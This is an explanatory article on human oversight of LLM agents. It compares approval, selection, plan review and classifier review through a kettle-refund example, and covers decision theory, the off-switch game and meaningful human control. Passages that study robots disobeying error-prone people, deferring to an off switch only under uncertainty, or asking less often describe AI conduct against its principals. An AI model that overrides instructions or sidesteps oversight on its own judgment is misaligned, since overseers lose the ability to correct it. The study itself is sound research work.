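# Human-in-the-loop control of LLM agents: who decides the next action

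## How an LLM agent picks its next action, and where a person can decide

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), a system that generates text, chooses actions and other software carries them out. The actions can be web searches, file edits, messages or payments. After each one, the model receives the result and chooses again, until it reports that it has finished. In human-in-the-loop control, a person takes part in this cycle while it runs. The person may pick from several actions the model suggests, approve or reject a single proposal, or watch and step in when something looks wrong. These arrangements differ mainly in who has *decision authority*, the power to settle which action runs next, as distinct from advising on it or reviewing it afterwards.

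*LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, gives the usual reasons for involving people. Models produce plausible falsehoods, and the errors add up when one action builds on another. Agents stall on long tasks that need expertise. Some of their mistakes do harm for which nobody is clearly accountable. The survey sorts what people contribute into information, feedback and control, and only control includes the authority to decide. A user who types in a password, for example, helps the agent without making a decision.

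### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for Codex CLI, a programming agent from OpenAI that runs on the user's own machine. Other agents follow much the same steps:

1. The harness, meaning the software around the model, puts together a prompt. It contains the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and the record of what has happened so far.
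2. The model reads the prompt and generates a response. This is either a message to the user, which ends the run, or a request for an *action module*: a unit of work the agent can run as one step, such as a tool call, a search or a drafting routine.
3. The request also carries arguments, the details the module needs, such as the words to search for or the sum to pay.
4. The harness executes the request.
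5. The harness adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

Suppose an assistant has five modules: "search mail", "open order page", "draft message", "send request" and "ask the user". A customer ordered a kettle on Monday, saw no confirmation and ordered it again on Tuesday. Both kettles arrived, and the box from Tuesday's order is already open. The shop takes back only unopened goods, so the refund has to be for Monday's order. The customer tells the assistant to get a refund for the duplicate order but doesn't mention that Tuesday's box is open.

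Without human input, the model requests "search mail" and gets back two confirmations. It requests "open order page" for each, and both pages show a delivered kettle at the same price. It then requests "draft message", followed by "send request" with Tuesday's order number, because the later of two identical orders looks like the duplicate. The run ends with a message that the refund is on its way. Every module was a sensible one to run, but the order number passed to "send request" was wrong.

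In an ordinary agent, the model makes the choice at steps 2 and 3, in a single stretch of generated text. The user writes before the loop starts and reads the result after it ends. In between, Bolin notes, an agent could make hundreds of tool calls. But the model only writes a request, which the harness has to act on, so a designer can have a person step in before the harness acts. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers who build on Claude models, the model determines which tools to call and the developer controls whether those calls may run. This control lets the developer block a call, but the model still picks which calls to request.

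Some agents also write a plan before they act. *Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems* (Sypherd, 2024) distinguishes implicit planning, in which the model typically chooses one step at a time, from explicit planning, in which it first writes out several steps. Implicit planning suits environments that change or are only partly visible to the agent, such as a web page. Explicit planning has the advantage that a person can read the plan.

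### One refund, five designs

Under *selection*, the model reads the two order pages and then offers a list of possible next actions, called the *action set*: request a refund for Tuesday's order, request one for Monday's, ask the shop about its returns policy, or search the mail again. The customer, who knows which box is open, chooses the refund for Monday's order. If the customer leaves without choosing, nothing runs. The customer can't choose an action the model left off the list, such as an exchange for a different kettle, unless they can also type in their own.

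How much the customer decides depends on how much detail each option shows. If the menu showed only module names, the customer could choose "send request", but the model would still fill in the order number, which is where this run goes wrong.

Software can also select the action. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), a programming agent generates several candidate actions from the same state, and a second model picks one and gives a sentence or two of rationale. The harness discards the other candidates. The selecting model receives the full transcript of the task but none of the reasoning behind the candidates. A customer returning a kettle is unlikely to read a full transcript, so they rely much more on how the agent words the options.

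In *per-action approval*, the agent proposes one action, such as sending a refund request for Tuesday's order, and the person decides only whether that action runs. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a version of this in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In Manual mode, the agent stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. If the person doesn't answer, the action does not run. In unattended sessions, the software denies any call that needs approval unless someone has set up a rule or a program to grant it. Users can also approve particular tools in advance, so that "search mail" runs without asking while "send request" still needs approval.

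The question doesn't show the customer Monday's order or any other alternative, and to catch the error the customer has to compare an order number with the slip in the open box. If the customer refuses, the model still chooses the next action. According to Anthropic, it receives a rejection message as the tool's result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

A small change to the interface moves this design towards selection. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), the agent predicts one action for each step of a plan from a fixed list of functions. The user can let the action run, give feedback and get a new prediction, or specify a different action, which the agent then executes directly. The last option lets the user choose the action, but only if they know what else the agent could do.

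With *plan approval*, the person accepts, edits or rejects a list of steps before any of them runs. If the person doesn't respond, nothing runs, so silence is safe here too. The agent might propose to find both confirmations, compare the order pages, draft a refund request for the duplicate and send it. The customer sees nothing wrong and accepts. But the plan doesn't specify which order is the duplicate. The agent fills in the order number later, when the customer is no longer deciding anything. Plan approval therefore doesn't let the person check what the agent learns after the approval or the arguments it fills in.

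Designers can narrow that gap by letting the agent investigate before it plans. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent first reads files and runs exploratory commands, then writes a plan that the user can edit directly. In the refund example, an agent that had looked at the order pages could name Tuesday's order in its plan, and the customer could then object to it. When users approve a plan in Claude Code, they also choose whether to check each edit by hand or let the agent continue without routine prompts, so approving the same plan can leave them with quite different amounts of control.

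With agent-initiated questions, the agent instead decides when the person gets a say. "Ask the user" is one of the modules the model can request. If it asks which kettle the customer wants to return, the answer resolves the problem. If the later order looks like the obvious duplicate, the model has no reason to ask, and the customer never learns that there was a question. In a design like Codex, a question ends the run until the user replies, but a harness could instead tell the model to go ahead on its best guess if no reply comes. Product settings also influence how often the agent asks. Claude Code's *auto mode*, which runs without routine prompts, nudges the model to keep working instead of stopping to clarify, though the model still asks when the user's instructions explicitly call for it.

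In the loosest of the five designs, the customer watches the agent and can interrupt it. The agent proposes, decides and acts while the customer reads its *trace*, the record of steps and stated reasons that the interface shows. Doing nothing counts as consent. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, pressing the escape key cancels the running tool call, while a typed correction waits until the current calls finish and reaches the model before its next step. Being able to interrupt is useful during an hour of file edits, where the damage builds up slowly and saved snapshots can restore the files. Anthropic warns that the snapshots don't cover actions on remote systems. The refund request is such an action, and the agent sends it in about the time the customer needs to read the line announcing it. The screen also never shows the options the model passed over.

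Products increasingly use software as the approver too. In *classifier review*, a second model allows or blocks each action instead of the user. Claude Code's auto mode works this way and is now the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Anthropic describes the classifier as blocking actions that go beyond the user's request, target unfamiliar infrastructure or appear to come from hostile text the agent has read. A refund request for the wrong kettle fits none of those descriptions, because it is within the task and goes to the right shop. The only information that shows it is wrong is in the customer's kitchen.

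### The ten-level scale

Engineers were classifying arrangements like these by level of automation long before language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of underwater vehicles and proposed ten levels. The most cited version comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), which presents the levels as a scale for making decisions and choosing actions. The table paraphrases that version and adds the five designs.

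| Level | What the computer does | Where the designs fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person makes all decisions and takes all actions | |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | Selection from a list of every possible action |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few | Selection from a short list |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Per-action approval; plan approval, for the plan as a whole |
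| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Interruption, if the agent waits before acting |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Interruption, if the agent doesn't wait; steps of an approved plan that run unchecked but visibly |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Closest match for agent-initiated questions |
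| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | |

The levels fit some cases only loosely. An agent that asks questions works at a high level until it asks, then drops to about level 3 for that one decision. Selection is also hard to place on the scale, because the person picks and the agent then does the work. The 2000 paper can describe this division because it splits a task into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and allows a different degree of automation for each. In the refund example, the agent does nearly all the searching, comparing and sending. Selection leaves only the decision to the customer, who relies on information the agent has gathered.

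Selection and per-action approval are two levels apart, although they can look similar on a screen, where both pause the agent and show the person buttons. An approver judges whether one action is good enough to run, while someone who selects judges which of several is best. If a refund and an exchange would both be acceptable, approval tends to produce whichever the agent proposes first, even if the customer would have preferred the other. The two also differ in effort. If four actions are plausible and the customer knows which is right, selection takes one pick. Approval takes 2.5 requests on average and four at worst, assuming the agent proposes the actions in random order without repeating any and the customer rejects each wrong one.

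Even at level 3, the agent keeps some power because it writes the list of options. Four badly chosen options constrain a person about as much as one badly chosen proposal, though the person may seem to have more freedom.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces newer schemes for AI agents back to this scale. It adopts the scheme from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which grades agents by the user's role. An operator directs every action, a collaborator shares the planning and the work, a consultant gives advice when the agent seeks it, an approver clears risky steps, and an observer can only monitor the agent and use an emergency off switch. Selection has no role of its own but falls somewhere between operator and collaborator, since the agent proposes the actions and the user decides on each one. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists how to prevent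 disengaged approvers from giving "meaningless approvals" as an open problem.

### Two senses of "human in the loop"

The phrase "human in the loop" can describe a person who decides with help from a machine, or a machine that decides while a person stands by to correct it. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* that many systems labeled human-in-the-loop are really "AI-in-the-loop", because the human is in control and the AI supports them. They also say researchers who evaluate such systems put too much weight on the model's performance and too little on the expert who uses it.

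"Human-in-the-loop" also has other meanings. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) reports that it often refers to interactive training, where people give a model input so that it improves. In debates about autonomous weapons, a human "in the loop" has to initiate the action, while a human "on the loop" can only abort it.

Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, apply the distinction between AI in the loop and human in the loop to agents. With AI in the loop, a person is involved throughout and makes the final decision. With a human in the loop, the AI drives the process and people step in only when risk, uncertainty or a policy calls for it. Cheng and Cheng expect authority to shift gradually from the person towards the agent as agents gain the ability to execute actions themselves.

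Selection counts as AI in the loop, at least for the pick itself. Agent-initiated questions and interruption count as human in the loop. Per-action approval is harder to classify, because the agent proposes every action and the person approves or rejects it. A company could truthfully describe it either way, and a buyer who hears only that there is a human in the loop has learned very little about who decides.

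### Over-reliance, automation bias and complementarity

*Over-reliance* means accepting a system's suggestion or action when it is wrong. The customer who approves the refund for Tuesday's order has over-relied on the agent. Under-reliance is the opposite error, rejecting a suggestion that was right. Over-reliance is easy to miss because it shows only when a suggestion is wrong. A reviewer's *catch rate* is the share of wrong or dangerous proposals they reject. If an agent makes 100 proposals and 5 are wrong, a person who approves everything without reading will be right 95 times but have a catch rate of zero.

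*Automation bias*, the tendency to let an automated system's output replace one's own search for information, produces such errors. They can be errors of commission, in which someone follows bad advice, as the customer did, or errors of omission, in which someone overlooks a problem because the system raised no alarm. Errors of omission are the likelier danger for a customer who is watching a trace scroll by, or who trusts the agent to ask whenever something is unclear. A person can also over-rely on a system without this bias, for instance because the screen didn't show the fact that would have exposed the mistake.

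Cheng and Cheng list over-reliance as a risk of AI in the loop and incorrect actions by the model as the risk of a human in the loop. But over-reliance is also a risk with a human in the loop, because an approver may trust the agent too much and approve a wrong action. This matters for their proposal that repeated approval of similar actions may indicate that those decisions are safe to automate. An inattentive reviewer would also produce a long run of approvals, and the record would look the same unless someone checked how the reviewer handled wrong proposals.

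*Complementarity* means that a person and an AI together do better than either alone. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* applies this standard to content moderation, testing whether people and a model together can outperform both the model and manual work. If customers working alone name the right order in 90 cases out of 100, the agent alone in 80, and the agent with a customer approving its requests in 88, then adding the person has improved on the agent but failed the test, because the combination still does worse than the customer alone. The combination may still be worth having if it saves the customer twenty minutes of searching through old mail, but that time saving should be weighed separately from accuracy.

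## Decision theory: when asking a person improves the outcome

Asking a person takes time and attention, and the person may give the wrong answer. Whether it is worth doing depends on how often the agent would be wrong, how much harm a mistake would do and how well the person spots mistakes. Decision theory combines all of these factors by giving each action an *expected utility*, which is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. The best choice is the action with the highest expected utility.

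### Horvitz's two thresholds

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this rule to LookOut, a Microsoft program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

If the program can only act or wait, and the user either wants help or doesn't, there are four possible outcomes, each with its own utility. Acting becomes a better choice as the probability that the user wants help rises. At one probability acting and waiting are equally good, and above that threshold the program should act. If the program can also ask, asking is usually worth less than acting when the user wants help, because the question delays them, but it does less damage when they don't. Asking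 is therefore the best choice for probabilities in the middle, so there are two thresholds, one between waiting and asking and one between asking and acting.

In the refund example, suppose the customer gains 10 points from a correct request, loses 40 from a wrong one, and loses 1 by answering a question. Let p be the probability that the agent has the right order.

- Doing nothing is worth 0.
- Acting is worth 10p − 40(1 − p).
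- Asking a customer who always answers correctly is worth 10p − 1.

If the agent can't ask, it should act once p passes 0.8. If it can ask, it should do nothing when p is below 0.1, ask when p is between 0.1 and 0.975, and act only when p is above 0.975.

The thresholds depend on the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in another task, which raises the threshold for acting, while a user in a hurry loses more from inaction, which lowers it. LookOut let users set both thresholds. It could also do less when its confidence was low, such as opening the calendar at the most likely week when it couldn't identify the day of a meeting.

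LookOut had to estimate whether the user had a goal at all. The user of an LLM agent has usually stated one, so the agent has to estimate whether a particular action, with particular arguments, serves it. The calculation is the same, but its result is only as reliable as the probability used. An agent that wrongly assigns a 99% probability to the later kettle order being the duplicate would send the wrong request even under Horvitz's rule.

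*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends the rule to LLM agents. It adds an option between asking and acting, which is to offer a suggestion or draft that the user can reject. It also counts loss of privacy as a drawback, along with interruptions, questions and wrong actions, and warns against treating a user's acceptance as a reward to maximize. An agent trained on acceptance alone would be rewarded as much for a careless approval as for an informed one.

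### What per-action approval is worth

Real customers sometimes approve a wrong proposal or reject a right one. Let a be the chance that the person accepts a right proposal, and let r, the catch rate, be the chance that they reject a wrong one. Let G be the gain from a right action, L the loss from a wrong one and c the cost of asking. A rejected proposal counts as zero because the action doesn't run.

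- Acting without asking is worth pG − (1 − p)L.
- Asking is worth paG − (1 − p)(1 − r)L − c.

Asking adds the difference, (1 − p)rL − p(1 − a)G − c, which is the harm the person prevents minus both the value of the right actions they refuse and the burden of asking.

With the payoffs from the refund example, an agent that is right 90% of the time gains an average of 9 − 4 = 5 by acting without asking. If the customer accepts 98% of right proposals and catches 90% of wrong ones, asking is worth 8.82 − 0.4 − 1 = 7.42. If the customer catches only 10% of wrong proposals, asking is worth 4.22, and the customer would be better off if the agent never asked. The two options are equal at a catch rate of about 0.295. Asking is therefore still slightly better when the customer misses seven in ten wrong proposals, because a wrong refund loses four times what a right one gains.

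If the person never erred and asking subtracted nothing from the total, the total would be 9, or 4 more than acting without asking. This difference is the *expected value of perfect information*, the most that any question about the action can be worth. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), which proposes a system that sorts agent actions into execute, ask and refuse, cites earlier work in which agents use this quantity to choose their questions.

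The catch rate also moves Horvitz's thresholds. With the same payoffs, and a customer who accepts 98% of right proposals, they are as follows:

| Catch rate | Asking is the best choice when p is |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | between 0.36 and 0.97 |
| 0.5 | between 0.70 and 0.94 |
| 0.1 | never |

When the catch rate is below about 0.145, the agent should never ask, whatever its confidence. It should act if it is fairly sure and do nothing otherwise.

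Approval is harder to justify for ordinary actions when the agent is more reliable. If the agent is right 99% of the time and each mistake loses 40 points, it loses an average of 0.4 points per decision. Asking a person loses 1 point, so it isn't worthwhile even if the person catches every mistake. If each mistake loses 400 points, the break-even catch rate is back at about 0.30. So as agents improve, a designer has reason to ask about fewer actions and to choose them by how much damage they could do.

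The same formula works for classifier review, where the reviewer is software. In *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, Samani and Atkeson (2026) recommend checking a model's output only when acting on it directly has a higher expected loss than checking it, including losses from the check's own mistakes. Their example comes from a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4, then a leading model, judged plans for rearranging blocks. It rejected 7 of 45 invalid plans and 1 of 55 valid ones. With the refund payoffs, running every plan unchecked would average −12.5 points per plan. Checking every plan and running only those that pass would raise the average to −10.8, but discarding all the plans would be better than either.

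Raising the catch rate can make other outcomes worse. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) compared a conventional approval prompt with a fuller screen. The fuller screen raised the catch rate from 45% to 76%, but it also lowered acceptance of harmless requests from 92% to 86% and doubled the median decision time. At p = 0.9 and the payoffs above, the conventional prompt is worth 5.05, barely more than not asking. The fuller screen is worth 5.76 if the penalty for asking stays at 1, but 4.76 if the penalty doubles along with the decision time.

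### What a choice of options is worth

Selection succeeds when two things happen: the action set contains a good action, and the person picks it. Its success rate is therefore

P(a good action is in the set) × P(the person picks it, given that it is there).

If an agent's single best suggestion is right 80% of the time and the customer always accepts it, the success rate is 80%. If the agent instead offers three options that include a good one 95% of the time, and the customer picks well in 90% of those cases, the success rate rises to 85.5%. If the customer picks well in only 80% of them, it falls to 76%. Offering three options therefore improves the outcome only if the customer picks well in more than about 84% of the cases where the list includes a good option.

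A longer list of options helps more when the options don't all fail together. If each of three options were acceptable 80% of the time and their errors were independent, at least one would be acceptable 99.2% of the time. If all three always failed together because they shared the same misreading of the task, the figure would stay at 80%. Options that one model generates from the same record of the task are likely to share some errors. Designers can also calibrate the length of the list so that it contains the right action with a probability they choose in advance.

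The success rate doesn't measure how bad the failures are. Suppose again that a right refund is worth 10 points, a wrong one −40 and a question −1. Suppose also that when the list includes a good option, the customer picks well 90% of the time and picks a wrong option the other 10%, and that the customer always declines when nothing on the list is right. Selection is then worth 3.75 points on average. Without a "none of these" button, the customer would have to choose something, and the value of selection would drop to 1.75.

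Per-action approval of the single suggestion, with the 0.98 acceptance rate and a catch rate of 0.9, is worth 6.04. It completes fewer correct refunds than selection, 78% against 85.5%, but it sends a wrong one only 2% of the time, against 9.5%. Selection catches up once the customer picks well about 95% of the time. So a somewhat careless chooser with a good list can do better than a careful approver when mistakes do little harm, but not when they do a lot. The calculation understates the value of approval a little, because the agent can usually try again after a rejection. It may also understate the value of selection, since seeing Monday's order next to Tuesday's could help the customer notice the difference. The formula takes the person's accuracy as given, so it can't be used to check this.

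### The off-switch game

So far, the designer has decided when the agent asks. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider whether an agent would have its own reasons to let a person decide. In their game, a robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but isn't sure what that is.

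Suppose a robot thinks an action is worth +10 to a person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for the person to decide, and the person always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only if it is good. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is 4 more than acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a fully rational person, waiting is never worse than acting, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

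Waiting for the person's decision helps the robot because the decision carries information about the action's value. Waiting would not help if the off switch were triggered at random, or if the robot were already certain of the action's value.

The gain from asking shrinks as the person makes more mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e, or 6 − 10e. This is 5 at an error rate of 10% and 2 at 40%, the same as acting at once. Above 40%, the robot does better by not asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool. The car has a fairly good estimate of what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

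For the case where the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive a general formula:

gain from waiting = σ² × (how strongly the person's consent depends on the action's value) − |μ| × P(the person overrides the robot's best guess).

The gain from asking a person grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the person's sensitivity to what is at stake. Overrides reduce the gain, and they reduce it more when the robot strongly expects the action to be good or bad. The paper's simplest model of human error assumes that people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake. That doesn't fit the kettle case well, because the customer approves the wrong refund when the screen hides the relevant fact, however much the refund matters.

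In the calculations of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. If a designer makes it more uncertain than that, it has a stronger reason to defer but becomes less useful, and its usefulness falls faster when it has more actions to choose from.

The game has a single round, the person is the robot's only source of information, and asking carries no penalty. If asking subtracts 1 point, the break-even error rate in the example falls from 40% to 30%. Developers don't normally build LLM agents around an explicit estimate of the user's utility, so the game shows what a well-designed agent would have reason to do, which may differ from what a given product does. The result matters more for questions the agent chooses to ask than for per-action approval, where the harness makes the agent wait whatever its incentives.

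### The case against obedience, and its limits

An agent that always does as it is told will repeat people's mistakes. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) model a person who gives a robot a series of orders, some of them mistaken, and a robot that tries to infer from them what the person really wants. They prove that a robot with a correct model of the person does at least as well as a blindly obedient one, and that always obeying is the best policy only if the person is perfectly rational. The more error-prone the person, the more the robot can eventually gain from using its own judgment, though it also learns more slowly because the orders are less informative.

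But this depends on the robot having the right model. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models lacked some of the features the person cared about disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than if they had simply followed orders. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features erred towards obedience and still outperformed blindly obedient ones. The kettle assistant is missing a feature that matters, because its records don't show which box is open. If the customer told it to return Monday's kettle and it returned Tuesday's instead, it would be replacing a good instruction with a worse guess.

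Milli and colleagues suggest a way to test whether a robot's model is missing something. The robot obeys for an initial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks how often its model could have made sense of an order on its own. If the model often fails, it is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually judge for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

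Later papers relax other assumptions of the off-switch game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any pattern of human error and any robot belief, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that if the person's rationality is limited, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the game to a long series of choices in which asking carries a penalty, and gives conditions under which an agent that gains by acting more independently can't make the person worse off.

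For LLM agents, the most relevant of these replies may be Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, who let each side know things that the other doesn't. In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one of the versions, again with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. The payoffs are:

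| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a person on version 1.0 should refuse, because a crash would lose more than a success would gain, and a person on 2.0 should agree. The average payoff is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant asks only about the code for 2.0 and runs the code for 1.0 without asking, since the worst outcome there is a mild failure. So even with a perfectly rational person, always deferring isn't the best policy.

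The weakness here is that the question omits which version the assistant's code was written for. If the assistant could include that, the person would approve exactly the right cases, for an average payoff of 2, and could make every decision. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other side can safely have the final say. Partial measures are less predictable, and giving the person somewhat more information can even lead the assistant to defer less. In the refund case, an approval screen that shows the number and date of both orders gives the customer what the agent knows, and the customer can add the fact about the box.

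### Models of when to ask

These models mostly deal with one decision at a time, but an agent may take dozens of steps. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out where to place confirmation requests in a longer task. They first watched eight people use commercial agents. After a bad result, participants typically went back to the start of the run, looked for the first wrong step, corrected it and waited for the agent to redo the rest. Less frequent checks leave more to search and redo after an error, but every check takes time, even when the agent has made no mistake.

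One model for scheduling user checks gives each step a probability of success and assumes that every step after a wrong one is also wrong. For each possible interval between checks, it adds the time to confirm the result to the expected time to find and redo a mistake. An algorithm then works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule with the lowest expected total time. In one example, five steps succeed with probabilities 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, and confirming, inspecting or redoing a step takes one unit of time each. Once the user has verified step 1, the best places to check are after steps 2, 3 and 5.

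Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people who supervised simulated agents as they shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. The schedule cut the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 seconds with a single check at the end to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred it. The saving was about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle. When the mistake came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5% slower. All the trials in this comparison contained a mistake. At the success rates Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of runs would contain none, and the extra checks would only slow those runs down, so the average saving in practice would be smaller.

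The model also measures only time and is built on the assumption that the user's verdict is correct. In the study with eight people, however, participants missed an existing mistake in 5 of 40 trials. Measuring only time also ignores the difference in harm between a mistake that takes 20 seconds to redo and a payment that nobody can reverse. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. Hossain and colleagues, who cite this model, take the moment of asking as fixed and study what the person should see then.

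Agents sometimes notice and fix their own errors, so *When to Intervene?* (2026) treats the response to a suspected error as a choice between stepping in now and waiting to see whether the agent recovers, which adds delay if it doesn't. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) limits how many questions an agent can ask and scores each session by the task reward minus a weighted penalty for using the user's attention. The penalty depends on the number of questions and on how demanding and how justified each one is.

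### Assumptions that need testing on people

A reviewer's catch rate may fall as the agent asks more often, because of *approval fatigue*, the decline in attention that follows many requests, most of them harmless. The approval formula doesn't include this effect, since it treats the catch rate as fixed. Suppose an agent makes 100 proposals a day, of which 20 look risky. Ten of the 100 are wrong, and 8 of those are among the risky-looking 20. A reviewer who sees only those 20 and catches 90% of the errors among them stops 7.2 errors a day on average. If seeing all 100 lowers the catch rate to 50%, the reviewer stops only 5 and answers five times as many requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this effect and finds that the safest policy sends the reviewer only some of the actions.

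Evidence from practice suggests such a decline. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that people who review code written by AI agents approve more of it over time and write 28% fewer comments. Some of that change may reflect justified trust in agents that have done well. How often errors occur may also affect how well reviewers catch them. Half of the proposals in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues were unsafe, so its catch rates may not hold for someone who sees one bad request a month.

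The formula also assumes that the person is equally likely to catch any wrong proposal. Suppose an agent makes ten wrong proposals. Nine would lose 10 points each and one would lose 310, so the average loss is 40, as in the refund example. A reviewer who catches the nine small errors but misses the large one has a catch rate of 0.9 but prevents only 90 of the 400 points of loss. This is equivalent to a catch rate of 0.225 in the formula, which is below the break-even point of 0.295. Experiments therefore need to measure which errors people catch as well as how many.

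Several checks may not be independent either. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of errors would together miss 1% if their mistakes were unrelated. If both rely on the same misleading summary, they may miss nearly the same 10%. Samani and Atkeson similarly warn that language models checking each other can make the same mistakes when they share training data or context. Errors can also span several steps. Hossain and colleagues describe an agent that copies confidential invoice rows into a file and later asks to send the file to an approved recipient. The request looks harmless on its own, so a careful reviewer who judges each action separately could approve it.

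## Arguments for and against keeping the decision with a person

Decision theory gives a person the decision only when that improves the expected result. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, defend human involvement on the same basis. They write the utility of an agent system as

U = V × S − C_h − C_e

where V is the value of a successful task, S is the success rate, C_h is the cost of the human effort and C_e is the cost of errors. The best amount of human involvement is whatever makes U largest. Zou and colleagues argue that today's agents still need a lot of it, but they expect the best amount to shrink as AI improves.

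On this view, a person's authority is temporary. Making it permanent requires reasons that would hold even if the agent were better at choosing actions. The three main candidates are that people form some preferences only when they see their options, that someone has to answer for the result, and that many small delegations can add up to a loss of control that nobody chose.

### Preferences that form once people see the options

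People often don't know what they want until they see what is available. Someone who asks an agent to book a week by the sea may have no view on whether a balcony matters more than a short walk to the beach until they have to choose between two hotels. Until then, even a very capable agent can't simply book the right hotel unless it can predict the preference they will form.

Zou and colleagues make a related point about open-ended research and creative work, where goals change along the way and people have to refine them. The argument favors letting users choose among options over asking them to approve each action, since a user who sees only one hotel may never realize that they care about being near the beach.

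The argument covers only some of an agent's actions, though. The customer with two kettles already wanted a refund before the agent acted, and the agent lacks only a fact about a box. Few people care which page an agent opens first. If a result is easy to undo, the user can form a preference after seeing it, as with a draft letter that the agent will rewrite on request. The case for choosing in advance is strongest when the action is hard to reverse and the right answer depends on the user's taste or values.

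An agent might also learn to predict the preference the user would form. That would be good enough if the user only cares about ending up in the right hotel, but not if they care about making the choice themselves.

Another difficulty is that if seeing options shapes what people want, whoever writes the options has some influence over their preferences. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites experiments with simulated court decisions, in which algorithmic risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople to give more weight to risk relative to other factors. An agent that sorts hotels by price may similarly make its user care more about price.

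### Responsibility for the result

The argument from responsibility has four premises:

1. When an action does harm, some person should answer for it.
2. The agent can't answer for it, because it is software.
3. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control.
4. A person who decides on each action controls it.

If all four are true, having a person decide each action ensures that someone can fairly answer for it. Zou and colleagues make a version of this argument. They note that existing law doesn't treat autonomous agents as formally accountable, and that when a person is part of the decision process, the operator or supervisor can often be designated the responsible party.

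The fourth premise is the weak one. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for *meaningful human control*, a principle from the debate on autonomous weapons. The principle holds that people, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about the use of force and morally responsible for them. The paper also applies the two conditions to systems such as self-driving cars.

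The *tracking* condition requires the system's behavior to change with the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. A correct result alone does not satisfy it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. The kettle assistant has a similar flaw because it assumes the later order is the duplicate. If the customer had opened Monday's box instead, the assistant would have requested the right refund, but only by luck.

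The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold that person to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody meets both requirements. The programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. The same could happen in an office if the agent's developer knows how often it fails and the employee who approves its actions knows only that they will be blamed.

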